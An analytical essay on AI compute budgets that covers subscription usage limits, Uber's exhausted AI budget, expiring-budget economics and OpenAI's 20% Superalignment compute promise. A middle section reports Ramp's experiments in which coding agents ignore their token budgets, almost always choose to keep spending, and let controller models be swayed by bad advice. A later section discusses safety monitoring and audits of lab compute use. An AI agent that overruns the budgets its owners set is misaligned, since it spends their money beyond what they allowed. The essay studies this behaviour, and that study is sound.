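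The AI Downside's *Claude Code's '25% Bigger' Weekly Limits Are a 17% Cut* (2026) reports that Anthropic deleted its first announcement and posted another that stated the 17% reduction. Reece (2026), a software developer who quotes the second announcement on his blog, still had to read it several times to understand that it was bad news. In Anthropic's defence, The AI Downside notes that the company had always described the larger increase as temporary and that running advanced models for a flat fee is expensive. But someone who had planned their work around the August limit had to do a sixth less each week or pay for more.

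### Resets and paid extra use

Both companies sometimes restore users' allowances ahead of schedule. OpenAI can restore them automatically or give users a "banked" reset, which they can save until it expires. After delays in the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave eligible subscribers one banked reset on September 3, another on September 4, and an automatic reset on September 7. Anthropic offered free resets on November 10 after fixing faults that had deducted too much from users' allowances. Exame's *Reset de uso do Claude* (2026) reports that the faults affected only some users, but that everyone on Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans could claim a reset until December 10.

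An automatic reset gives the most to users who have saved the least. A user with 5% of the allowance left gains 95 percentage points, while one with 90% left gains 10. If users expect these resets, they have less reason to save. A banked reset avoids this problem because the user chooses when to use it, just as the reviewer chooses when to use the last audit.

OpenAI also sells resets to some Plus and Pro subscribers. *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets* explains that a purchase brings the next weekly allowance forward. Suppose a user runs out on Tuesday and the next reset is due on Friday. If the user buys a reset and resumes work on Tuesday, the full allowance is available immediately, but the following reset comes a week after that. The user has gained three days, not an extra week's allowance. Buying on Thursday would gain only one day, so a user who needs only a little more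 work that day may do better to buy credits.

Credits pay for use beyond the allowance. Anthropic charges its standard API rates for this use and lets users set a monthly spending limit, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*. Credits bought on or after December 7, 2026 generally expire after 12 months, while those bought earlier don't expire.

OpenAI's system can start using a credit balance without asking the user. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* warns that a saved instruction such as "ask me before using credits" doesn't add an approval step. Users can also let the assistant redeem a banked reset when 10% or less of the five-hour or weekly allowance remains. An agent working overnight could therefore use up its owner's reserve.

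### The limits in December 2026

The table combines information from the companies' help pages from November, including OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex*. The OpenAI rows cover Work and Codex, except the Go row, which covers only Codex.

| Plan | Five-hour limit | Longer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | Yes | Weekly |
| Claude Max | Yes | Weekly, with another for Fable models |
| Claude Ultra, verified account | No | Weekly, with another for Fable models |
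| ChatGPT Go | No | Monthly |
| ChatGPT Plus and Business Standard | Yes | Weekly |
| ChatGPT Pro, all three levels | No | Weekly |

Anthropic and OpenAI both let people who pay enough do a lot of work in a short time. Anthropic's March rule on peak hours may no longer apply, since its help pages from October and November 2026 on usage limits and credits don't mention peak hours.

OpenAI was still changing its allowances. Its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* says the company cancelled a cut to its $200 plan that it had announced on September 29, and doubled the allowances on its $100 and $500 plans. On December 1, TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reported that ordinary ChatGPT use now came out of the same allowance as Codex. OpenAI had also corrected what Sottiaux called a "billing mistake" for GPT-6.2, so users of that model could reach their limits up to 40% faster. The user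 quoted in the headline had used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes.

Limits on the uses that take the least compute had instead loosened. In August, OpenAI announced that it would stop limiting text-only messages for Free and Go accounts but keep limits on images, voice and attached files, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*.

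### Posted prices, quotas and queues

A provider with too little capacity for a busy hour can charge for each use, give everyone a quota or make people wait.

| Method | Whom it favours | What the user can plan |
|---|---|---|
| Posted price | People with valuable work or plenty of money | Work can continue, but the final bill is uncertain |
| Quota | People who spread their work out or avoid busy hours | The bill is fixed, but work may stop without much warning |
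| Queue | People who can wait | The bill can stay fixed, but the finishing time is uncertain |

Anthropic and OpenAI combine a quota with a posted price. The subscription covers a limited amount of work, and people who need more can buy credits. This suits a company that can bill a client for the extra use. It is harder on a weekend programmer on OpenAI's forum, who would have had to buy credits regularly or move to a plan that cost five times as much. 凤凰网 also reports complaints that even $20 a month is a lot of money for many developers outside the United States.

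A quota is easy to plan around only if users know how much work it covers. OpenAI estimates that a Plus user can send between 5 and 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in five hours, or between 350 and 3,000 to GPT-6 Luna. An Astra message therefore uses roughly 70 times as much of the allowance as a Luna message. OpenAI also states that Fast mode uses the allowance at 2.5 times the standard rate. But users can't tell whether an afternoon's work will fit when the estimate for a single model spans a ninefold range.

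Credits have a known price, but the user doesn't know how many tokens a task will need. Wong's pricing model addresses this problem from the provider's side. A monthly spending limit prevents an unexpectedly large bill, but work stops when the user reaches the limit.

The companies' help pages don't describe a queue for subscribers who reach a limit. A queue would suit the background jobs that Anthropic asked people to move to quieter hours, because the system could hold each job until capacity was free. It would be much less useful to a developer who needs an answer before writing the next line of code. With no effective limit, too much demand leads to slow responses or outages, and an urgent request is as likely to fail as a trivial one.

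## Annual budgets that run out early or are rushed at the end

A company that sets its AI budget once a year can be stuck with a misjudgment for much longer than an Anthropic or OpenAI subscriber, whose weekly allowance renews within days. In April 2026, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company had already used up its AI budget for the year and that he was "back to the drawing board", according to The Information's *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets* (2026).

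### Uber's budget and its new limits

Reports differ on which budget Uber used up and how quickly. Fortune (2026) describes a budget for AI coding tools that lasted four months, while Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, writes that Uber spent its whole IT budget in the first quarter. Naga's interview supports only the claim that an AI budget lasted "a few months". Uber's own account of its spending gives no dollar totals, so outsiders can't tell how large the overrun was.

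The timing of Uber's budget helps explain why its forecast was too low. Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, points out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. Uber then increased demand itself with leaderboards that ranked engineers by how much they used the tools. An engineer who gained standing by using more tokens in effect faced a negative shadow price.

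Uber responded by limiting each employee to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, such as Cursor or Claude Code, though employees could ask permission to spend more (Lung, 2026, *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget*). Someone who used two tools could therefore spend $3,000 a month. Total spending could also grow with the number of users. If 1,000 people each spent the full amount on one tool, the bill would be $1.5 million a month, and with 7,000 people it would be $10.5 million.

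Medisetty (2026), an Uber engineer, writes in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* that the number of weekly users grew sevenfold between February and August, and weekly requests grew 9.4 times. Yet he says total spending has "relatively stabilized" since April. His chart's caption describes costs as rising overall from February, so most of the increase probably came before April. By August, Uber had also replaced the separate limits with one spending tier per person across all interactive tools. Employees receive alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of their expected spending and need a manager's approval to move to a higher tier.

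Medisetty attributes the savings mainly to making each request cheaper. Uber gives simple subtasks to cheaper models and condenses a session's history once it reaches 400,000 tokens. It also pays the model provider to store that history for an hour instead of five minutes. Storing tokens for an hour costs 2 times their normal price, storing them for five minutes costs 1.25 times, and each reuse costs 0.1 times. If an engineer leaves for 20 minutes, the five-minute copy expires and Uber has to pay 1.25 times the normal price again instead of 0.1. Avoiding this saves 1.15 times the normal price, which is more than the extra 0.75 for longer storage, so one such break in an hour justifies it.

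With the model held constant, the cost of 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak, enough to offset a rise of about 50% in requests. If requests grew faster than that after April, something else, such as the move to cheaper models, must have made up the difference. In August, Naga wrote that costs had fallen "not because we've restricted access" (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). But a $1,500 limit does restrict access, even if employees can ask to exceed it. Uber introduced the limits and the technical changes within a few months of each other, and its figures don't separate their effects.

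Uber kept spending after its annual budget was gone, so it must have found more money. The budget was closer to a forecast than a fixed stock. When a company can add money to its AI budget, the shadow price of a dollar in that budget should not exceed what the dollar is worth elsewhere in the company. To apply this test, the company must estimate what the extra AI use is worth. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that it was very hard to connect the growth in use with more useful features for customers.

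### How growth defeats an equal monthly plan

Suppose a company has an annual budget of 12 units and plans to use one a month. It uses one in January, and use then grows by 50% a month. That is slightly faster than at Uber, where requests grew by an average of 40% to 45% a month from February to August. The table shows how much the company would have to cut its use at the end of each month to make the rest of the budget last through December.

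| Month | Units used | Total used | Left for each remaining month | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
| February | 1.50 | 2.50 | 0.95 | 37% |
| March | 2.25 | 4.75 | 0.81 | 64% |
| April | 3.38 | 8.13 | 0.48 | 86% |

At the end of February the company is only half a unit over its plan, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a busy month. Meeting demand in May would take 5.06 units, but only 3.88 are left, so the money runs out about three quarters of the way through the month. Meeting all demand through December would take about 257 units, more than 21 times the budget.

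A better forecast would show that the company was already spending too much in January, though it would not provide the missing units. Spending that month was exactly on plan, but the least valuable requests used money that the company could have saved for better ones later. With a revised forecast in February, the company could raise its threshold early and refuse only the least valuable work, or ask for more money while it still had time to make the case. Advertising software makes this kind of correction after every auction. A company that reviews its budget every quarter would not notice the problem until it needed a cut of 64%.

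A reserve extends a budget by less time than its size suggests. An extra 3 units, a quarter of the original budget, would keep the company going for only two more weeks, until early June. Even a doubled budget would last only until early July. The money for a reserve must also be taken from other uses. IT-Online's *Enterprises risk undermining AI returns* (2026) reports that 54% of 150 finance executives surveyed by Gartner planned to pay for higher AI spending in 2027 partly by cutting administrative staff and costs. A Gartner analyst warned that companies were leaving narrow buffers for unexpected costs.

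Reserves are more useful for covering the time a company takes to react. Most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use after costs exceeded approved limits, according to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026). At May's rate in the example, five working days would use about 1.2 units, or a tenth of the annual budget. Alerts can provide some of the same protection. Alerts set at 50% and 80% of the annual budget would arrive about six weeks and two weeks before the money ran out.

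Budgets can also be wrong because token prices change. According to ITPro's *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’* (2026), an index of token prices fell from above $2 per million in June to $0.95 on October 25. A company that had budgeted at June's price could then buy about twice as many tokens as planned. But bills can grow even when tokens get cheaper. Rogelberg cites a brief by the consultancy Bain that found token costs halved in a year while use grew by 450%, which together would make a bill 2.75 times as large.

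*Businesses Finding It Harder to Predict AI Spending* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a test of more than 6,800 tasks in which models with lower prices per token cost more to use than higher-priced ones in 32% of scenarios. It also cites a survey in which only 11% of almost 400 businesses could project their AI costs accurately. *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* (TechRadar) describes a Capgemini poll of 500 executives, in which 59% reported spending more on AI than expected and 20% of organisations exceeded their budget by more than 30%. Capgemini, a consultancy, advises companies on AI, and the executives were describing their own organisations. The surveys are good evidence that overruns are common but weaker evidence of their size.

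### When unspent money expires

A department with expiring money left at the end of the financial year faces a shadow price of zero, like the reviewer on the last day of the four-case example. For the department, buying almost anything it can get in time is better than losing the money, even if another part of the organisation could use that money better. If the department also expects underspending to shrink next year's budget, its shadow price falls below zero, and it has a reason to buy things it doesn't want.

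*Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) studies purchases by the US federal government. Spending in the last week of the financial year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, so that week accounted for almost 9% of annual spending, compared with about 2% if agencies had spread it evenly.

A rush at the end does not prove waste, because an agency that saves for emergencies will have money left after a quiet year and may spend it well. Liebman and Mahoney therefore also compared the quality of information technology projects, and found that those agencies bought at the end of the year had substantially lower ratings. The pattern fits their model, in which agencies save while their needs are uncertain and then spend what remains on less valuable projects. It is less clear how much of the difference the deadline itself causes,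 since the projects agencies leave until last may be unusual in other ways.

Letting agencies keep unused money should reduce the year-end rush if the deadline is the problem. Siemroth (2022), in *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending*, reports that Liebman and Mahoney found smaller surges where agencies could carry over some unused money. He also cites Stuart Baumann's study of British government agencies, which found that procrastination explains part of the rush. Rollover would do little to reduce procrastination, so Baumann suggests making late spending more expensive than early spending.

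### How much unused money to carry over

Siemroth's own model is about how much unspent money a department should be able to keep when only the department knows what it needs. The model covers two years, each with its own budget. Spending on real needs benefits both the department and the organisation. Spending beyond those needs, such as on a conference at a beach resort, has some value to the department but none to the organisation.

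For example, suppose a department gets $100,000 a year and needs only $60,000 this year. Next year it will need either $80,000 or $130,000, which are equally likely. It values a dollar of extras at 20 cents. If unused money expires, it spends the remaining $40,000 on extras. If it can carry money over, it saves $30,000, because that money has an even chance of being needed next year. The other $10,000 could pay only for extras in either year, so the department may as well spend it now.

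If the department can keep only 75% of what it saves, it must save $40,000 to have an extra $30,000 next year, and the organisation gets the other $10,000 back.

| Share of unused money the department keeps | Spent on extras this year | Carried over | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 100% | $10,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| 75% | $0 | $30,000 | $10,000 |

Partial rollover has a drawback when less money is left over. If the department had needed $80,000 this year, it would have carried over $20,000 under full rollover but only $15,000 at 75%, which would cover less of a possible shortfall next year. Siemroth finds that full rollover is best in most versions of his model.

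The organisation can also audit departments that spend a lot. Siemroth shows that it should usually audit all spending above a threshold and none below it. Suppose it audited only totals between $1 million and $2 million and those above $3 million. A department that needed $1 million could then spend $3 million without an audit, so auditing the lower range would achieve nothing. If the penalty is severe enough, only departments with real needs spend above the threshold. As with the hospital's warnings, the audits then find no misuse, but the organisation has to keep paying for them.

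A smaller budget leaves less to waste but may not cover real needs. Siemroth therefore recommends it only when money is scarce or the department's work has low priority. His model assumes that each year's needs are independent of the previous year's, which does not suit fast-growing AI spending. The model also leaves out the fear of future cuts. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, a business school, Liebman and Mahoney advise Congress not to divert saved funds to other purposes or cut later budgets because an agency has saved. Without those commitments, agencies would probably refuse to save.

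### Coding agents that approve their own spending

An AI agent can face the same conflict as a department, since it benefits from finishing its task while someone else pays for the tokens. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes experiments on whether agents can ration their own spending. Ramp sells spending controls to companies, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

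Ramp gave GPT-5.4 software problems from SWE-bench Verified and a budget of 50,000 tokens for each. Ramp put a counter of the remaining tokens in the prompt, with a warning that running out meant failing the task. In over 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget, and average token use barely changed. Giving lower scores for using more tokens made no difference either. When Ramp added a tool for requesting more tokens, the agent never used it in over 5,000 turns.

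Ramp then forced the agent to choose between continuing and stopping when it reached the limit. With continuing as the default, the agent chose it 97% of the time. Wording that presented both options equally reduced this to 79%. The wording therefore influenced many decisions, but whether 79% is too high depends on how many of the tasks would have succeeded with more tokens. An agent told only to finish has nothing to gain by stopping, so for that agent the shadow price of a token is zero.

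Next, Ramp gave the decision to a separate model, called the controller, which saw the task and a record of the work but not the coding agent's opinion of its own progress. The controller scored 1 for approving a task that succeeded, 0 for approving one that failed and ½ for refusing. It should therefore approve only if the chance of success is above 50%, so the half point works as a shadow price. Ramp tested six models on 100 tasks, half of which would succeed with more tokens, so approving everything would have been right half the time.

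| Information given to the controller | Lowest accuracy among the six models | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The task and the work so far | 49% | 67% |
| The same, plus the average success rate | 52% | 62% |
| The same, plus the correct odds for that task | 100% | 100% |
| The same, plus good advice from a "colleague" | 64% | 100% |
| The same, plus bad advice from a "colleague" | 6% | 52% |

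Given only the task and the work so far, two of the six models, Claude Opus 4.7 (67%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (65%), did clearly better than guessing. Ramp's figures don't match its statement that the other four approved almost every request. GPT-5.4, for example, approved 58% of the tasks that deserved more tokens and 60% of those that didn't.

A separate controller is not responsible for finishing the task, but it still needs good judgement. Ramp reports no accuracy for the coding agent's own decisions on these 100 tasks, so the experiment does not show that a separate controller makes better ones. The biggest improvement came from providing the odds of success, which a company would have to estimate from past tasks. Even a brief bad recommendation misled most of the models, which suggests that the controller should not see the coding agent's arguments.

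Ramp cites outside research in support, including *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) by Liu and colleagues. Ramp interprets that paper as showing that budgets affect agents only when a separate system tracks spending and helps plan it. Ramp's own agent had only a command line, so an agent with better planning tools might respond differently to a counter.

### The cost of each remedy

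| Remedy | Problem it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rollover | Low-value spending before a deadline | Less central control and more room to procrastinate |
| Smaller periods | An early overrun that uses up the whole year's money | More deadlines and less money for busy months |
| Reserve | Unexpected costs and slow reactions | Useful work that has to wait while money sits idle |
| Separate approval | Spending by someone with no reason to stop | Delay, reviewers' time and mistaken refusals |

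Rollover would not have helped Uber, which had nothing left to carry over. Shorter budget periods would have revealed the problem sooner, but they can cause a rush to spend at the end of each period. Suppose an engineer needs $500 of tokens in March and $2,500 in April, which a $3,000 budget for the two months would cover. With $1,500 a month and no rollover, the engineer has an extra $1,000 to spend or lose in March and is $1,000 short in April. Letting unused money carry over for a month or two would solve this, but it would also allow more people to spend heavily at the same time.

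Separate approval makes sense only for fairly large requests, because a few minutes of a manager's time can cost more than the tokens a small request uses. Uber's tiers avoid most of this cost because a manager decides only when someone wants to move to a higher tier. A reserve also needs someone to decide when to release it. If it expires with the rest of the budget, that person will face the same pressure to spend it in December.

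## OpenAI's promise of compute for alignment research

Uber spent its AI budget too quickly. A budget can also fail because the organisation that promised it never releases it. Several people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team say this happened there. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 to work on superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to follow human intentions when they are much smarter than people.

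In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to an effort to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". The announcement therefore gives an amount and an end date, July 2027, but no yearly amounts and no way for outsiders to check that OpenAI delivered the compute. OpenAI said that solving the problem would include convincing other researchers that it had done so, which would be a check on the result but not on the compute.

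OpenAI's promise covered a share of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the amount didn't have to grow with the company. Unused chip time can't be saved, so OpenAI could only carry forward the researchers' claim to time on later chips, and that claim was useful only if the company honoured it.

### The team's requests for computing power

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports the accounts of about six anonymous people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. The sources said that the team's share never came close to 20% and that executives routinely refused its flex requests. One said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

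That source also said that nobody had told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year or 5% each year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% for three years and most of the computing power in the fourth.

Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, complained publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who later returned. Another said the problem had existed from the start. The sources also said that only Sutskever had enough influence inside the company to argue successfully for the team's share. If so, the four-year budget depended on him keeping that influence.

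OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model". That summer, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five US senators asked Altman how OpenAI would dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it would not, what percentage it was dedicating. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would keep its promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). The promise ran until 2027 and had no yearly schedule, so it didn't require OpenAI to dedicate any particular amount of compute by 2024.

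Altman then described the promise as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post that NDTV reproduces. The 2023 announcement partly supports him. OpenAI said in it that it expected many teams to contribute, so a small share for one team doesn't prove that it broke its promise. However, OpenAI reserved the 20% for superintelligence alignment and described the new team's work as additional to its safety work on current models such as ChatGPT. Counting all safety work toward the 20% would make the promise much easier to keep.

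OpenAI had dissolved the team by the time of the senators' letter. Kahn reports that it reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people, within the company. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI said it had moved them into its broader research arm so that they would not be isolated. Working alongside the people who build the models could make safety research more useful, but the promise is harder to check without a single team whose computing use outsiders can ask about. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* reported in August 2024 that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had left.

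A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. That is far below 20%, but it matches the early years of the last schedule Kahn's source described, in which most of the computing power comes in the fourth year.

### Why the schedule matters

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's computing power could supply 100 units a year in July 2023 and triples every year after that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, finds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has grown faster than the world's total, which supports rapid growth but not this exact rate. The table shows the share of OpenAI's total that each schedule would give to alignment research.

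| Year | Company's total | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit for three years, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The first schedule delivers 80 units and the other two deliver 20. If OpenAI's total compute triples each year, it has 4,000 units over the four years, so the promised 20% could be as little as 0.5% of its compute. Even if the total only doubled each year, the 5 units a year from an equal split would be 0.6% of it by the fourth year. To keep the share at 5% with the total tripling, OpenAI would have to provide 5, 15, 45 and then 135 units, which is 200 in all, or ten times the amount in an equal split.

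Growth also gives a company a reason to delay, because providing 17 units would take 17% of its computing power in the first year but only 0.6% in the fourth. At each quarterly meeting, executives could refuse the team's request in favour of a product and still tell themselves that they would deliver everything later. Since OpenAI had not set yearly amounts, nobody could show that it was behind schedule.

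### Reasons to spend early

Research takes time to produce results, and earlier results can affect more of what follows. Suppose each of the four years carries one unit of danger and a research project reduces all later danger by 20%. Finishing it at the end of the first year removes 0.6 units of danger, while finishing it at the end of the third removes only 0.2. The relative advantage of finishing early shrinks if danger grows as models improve. If the four years carry 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, finishing early removes 2.8 units and finishing late removes 1.6.

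In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) builds this effect into a model of a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger models. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. In the main scenario, progress takes 18 months and the company's computing power doubles every six months. The starting plan gives safety research 5% of the computing power and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan assumes rather than estimates.

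Gan then compares ways to shift computing power from customers to safety, all with the same total loss of service. A constant safety share of about 15% lowers the chance of catastrophe to 58%. A share of 26% that falls back to 5% after the first 30% of the progress lowers it to 52%. Adjusting the share in twelve steps, starting at more than a third, lowers it to 51%. So most of the gain from better timing comes from a single early period with a high safety share. Raising the share early also takes less service away from customers than raising it later, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer then.

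These results depend on the assumption in Gan's model that what safety researchers learn depends on their share of the company's computing power, not on the amount they get. This matters a great deal for OpenAI's promise. If the assumption is right, 17 units would teach researchers far more in the first year than in the fourth. If learning depends on the amount instead, growth in computing power is a weaker reason to spend early, though knowledge gained early still protects more of the future.

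In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI also gave a reason to start early. It expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially" as it learned more. Early experiments can show which methods deserve a large test later, so a team that gets almost no computing power for three years may not know how best to use what it gets in the fourth.

### Reasons to save

The same announcement also offers a reason to save compute. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. Under that plan, a unit of compute would achieve much more after the automated researcher existed than before. In the example with growing danger, waiting until the end of the third year would be better if the same project could then reduce later danger by more than 35% instead of 20%.

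In Gan's main scenario, the best plan shifts computing power from safety towards customers over time unless safety research quickly becomes more productive. If productivity rises steadily with the models' ability, it must grow more than 3.16-fold over the 18 months for the shift to reverse. An automated researcher might raise productivity that much, but OpenAI would first need computing power to build and test it.

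Some safety work also has to wait for later models, since nobody can test a model before it exists. Kahn reports that after Leike left, Altman and Brockman put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. Newer models can also need more monitoring while in use. In August 2026, OpenAI said its new safety monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If this monitoring covered all of OpenAI's work, it would account for 20 of every 120 units of compute, or about 17% of the total. A company that counted monitoring as safety work could then come close to a 20% promise without doing any alignment research.

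A team might reasonably use a moderate amount of computing power on early experiments and save the rest for large tests. In the four-case example's terms, the shadow price of early computing power would be high because a later unit could achieve more. But that price assumes that the team will receive the later unit. If there is only an even chance that executives will honour the claim, a later unit has to be worth more than twice as much as an early one to justify waiting. The refusals that Kahn describes would have given the team good reason to ask for its computing power as early as possible.

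OpenAI also didn't say which work would give up the promised computing power. Gan finds that, in the main scenario, a company loses less by taking it from customers if it can move research chips to customers once progress is complete. Taking it from research on stronger models becomes the better choice if that research uses more than about 64% of the total, because a small cut then causes little delay. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so research alone may not have passed 64%.

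Gan compares constant shares of compute chosen before and after learning how productive safety research will be. Choosing beforehand does almost as well, unless safety research also speeds up the development of stronger models. Except in that case, the result weakens the objection that a company can't choose a sensible schedule until it knows how productive the research will be.

### Commitments in 2025 and 2026

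No leading developer appears to have made a comparable promise in 2025 or 2026, whether of a share of computing power or a number of safety staff. The closest statements are disclosures, plans for outside evaluators and proposed conditions for building stronger models.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week is a short sample, and a large training run that week would have lowered the figure. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research often needs less computing power than training the largest models, so a low share does not prove neglect.

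The 6% excludes computing power that serves customers, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%. If research and development used half of Anthropic's computing power, safety work would use 3% of the total. At the assumed growth rate, an equal split of OpenAI's promise would require about 0.2% of OpenAI's total by July 2026. Anthropic, which made no such promise, may therefore give safety a larger share than OpenAI's promise required.

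Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its systems and data, and that they will monitor figures like this one. The public may still be unable to check the evaluators' conclusions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Labs could object to publishing details of their computing use for the same reason.

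OpenAI began its own outside assessments in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Later that month, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Such a rule could be better than a spending promise, because a company can spend 20% of its compute on safety research and still learn too little. But under that rule alone, researchers wouldn't know how much compute they will have next year.

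| Statement | Amount of computing power | Period | Way to verify delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 promise | 20% of what it had secured | Four years, with no yearly schedule | None stated |
| Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure | 6% of research and development, measured but not promised | One week | Planned outside evaluators |
| OpenAI's November 2026 assessments | None reported | A first phase | Outside evaluators, for safeguards but not for a share of computing power |
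| OpenAI's November 2026 proposal | None reported | Before each capability threshold | Evidence of sufficient safeguards |

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest how an auditor could check what share of its compute a company uses for a given purpose. Each company would record the purpose, chip type and hours of every job in a database, and would count an hour on an old chip for less than an hour on a new one. Dean and Larsen consider these records alone too easy to manipulate, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of a company's total, an auditor could distinguish 20% from 2% but might not distinguish 6% from almost nothing. Classifying the jobs would also require judgement, because legitimate safety research can help to build stronger models.

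*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes tying the amount to AI progress instead of dates. It asks companies to devote 25% of their computing power to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and to raise the share after that. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. Because the commitment is a share of a company's computing power, the amount grows as the company does, which avoids the decline in the table of OpenAI's possible schedules. However, ptd cites an estimate that AI will surpass top human experts at a score of about 210, which would leave little time for research after the 25% took effect. A company could also meet the target while devoting very little compute to safety research in the years when, on Gan's assumptions, it does the most good.
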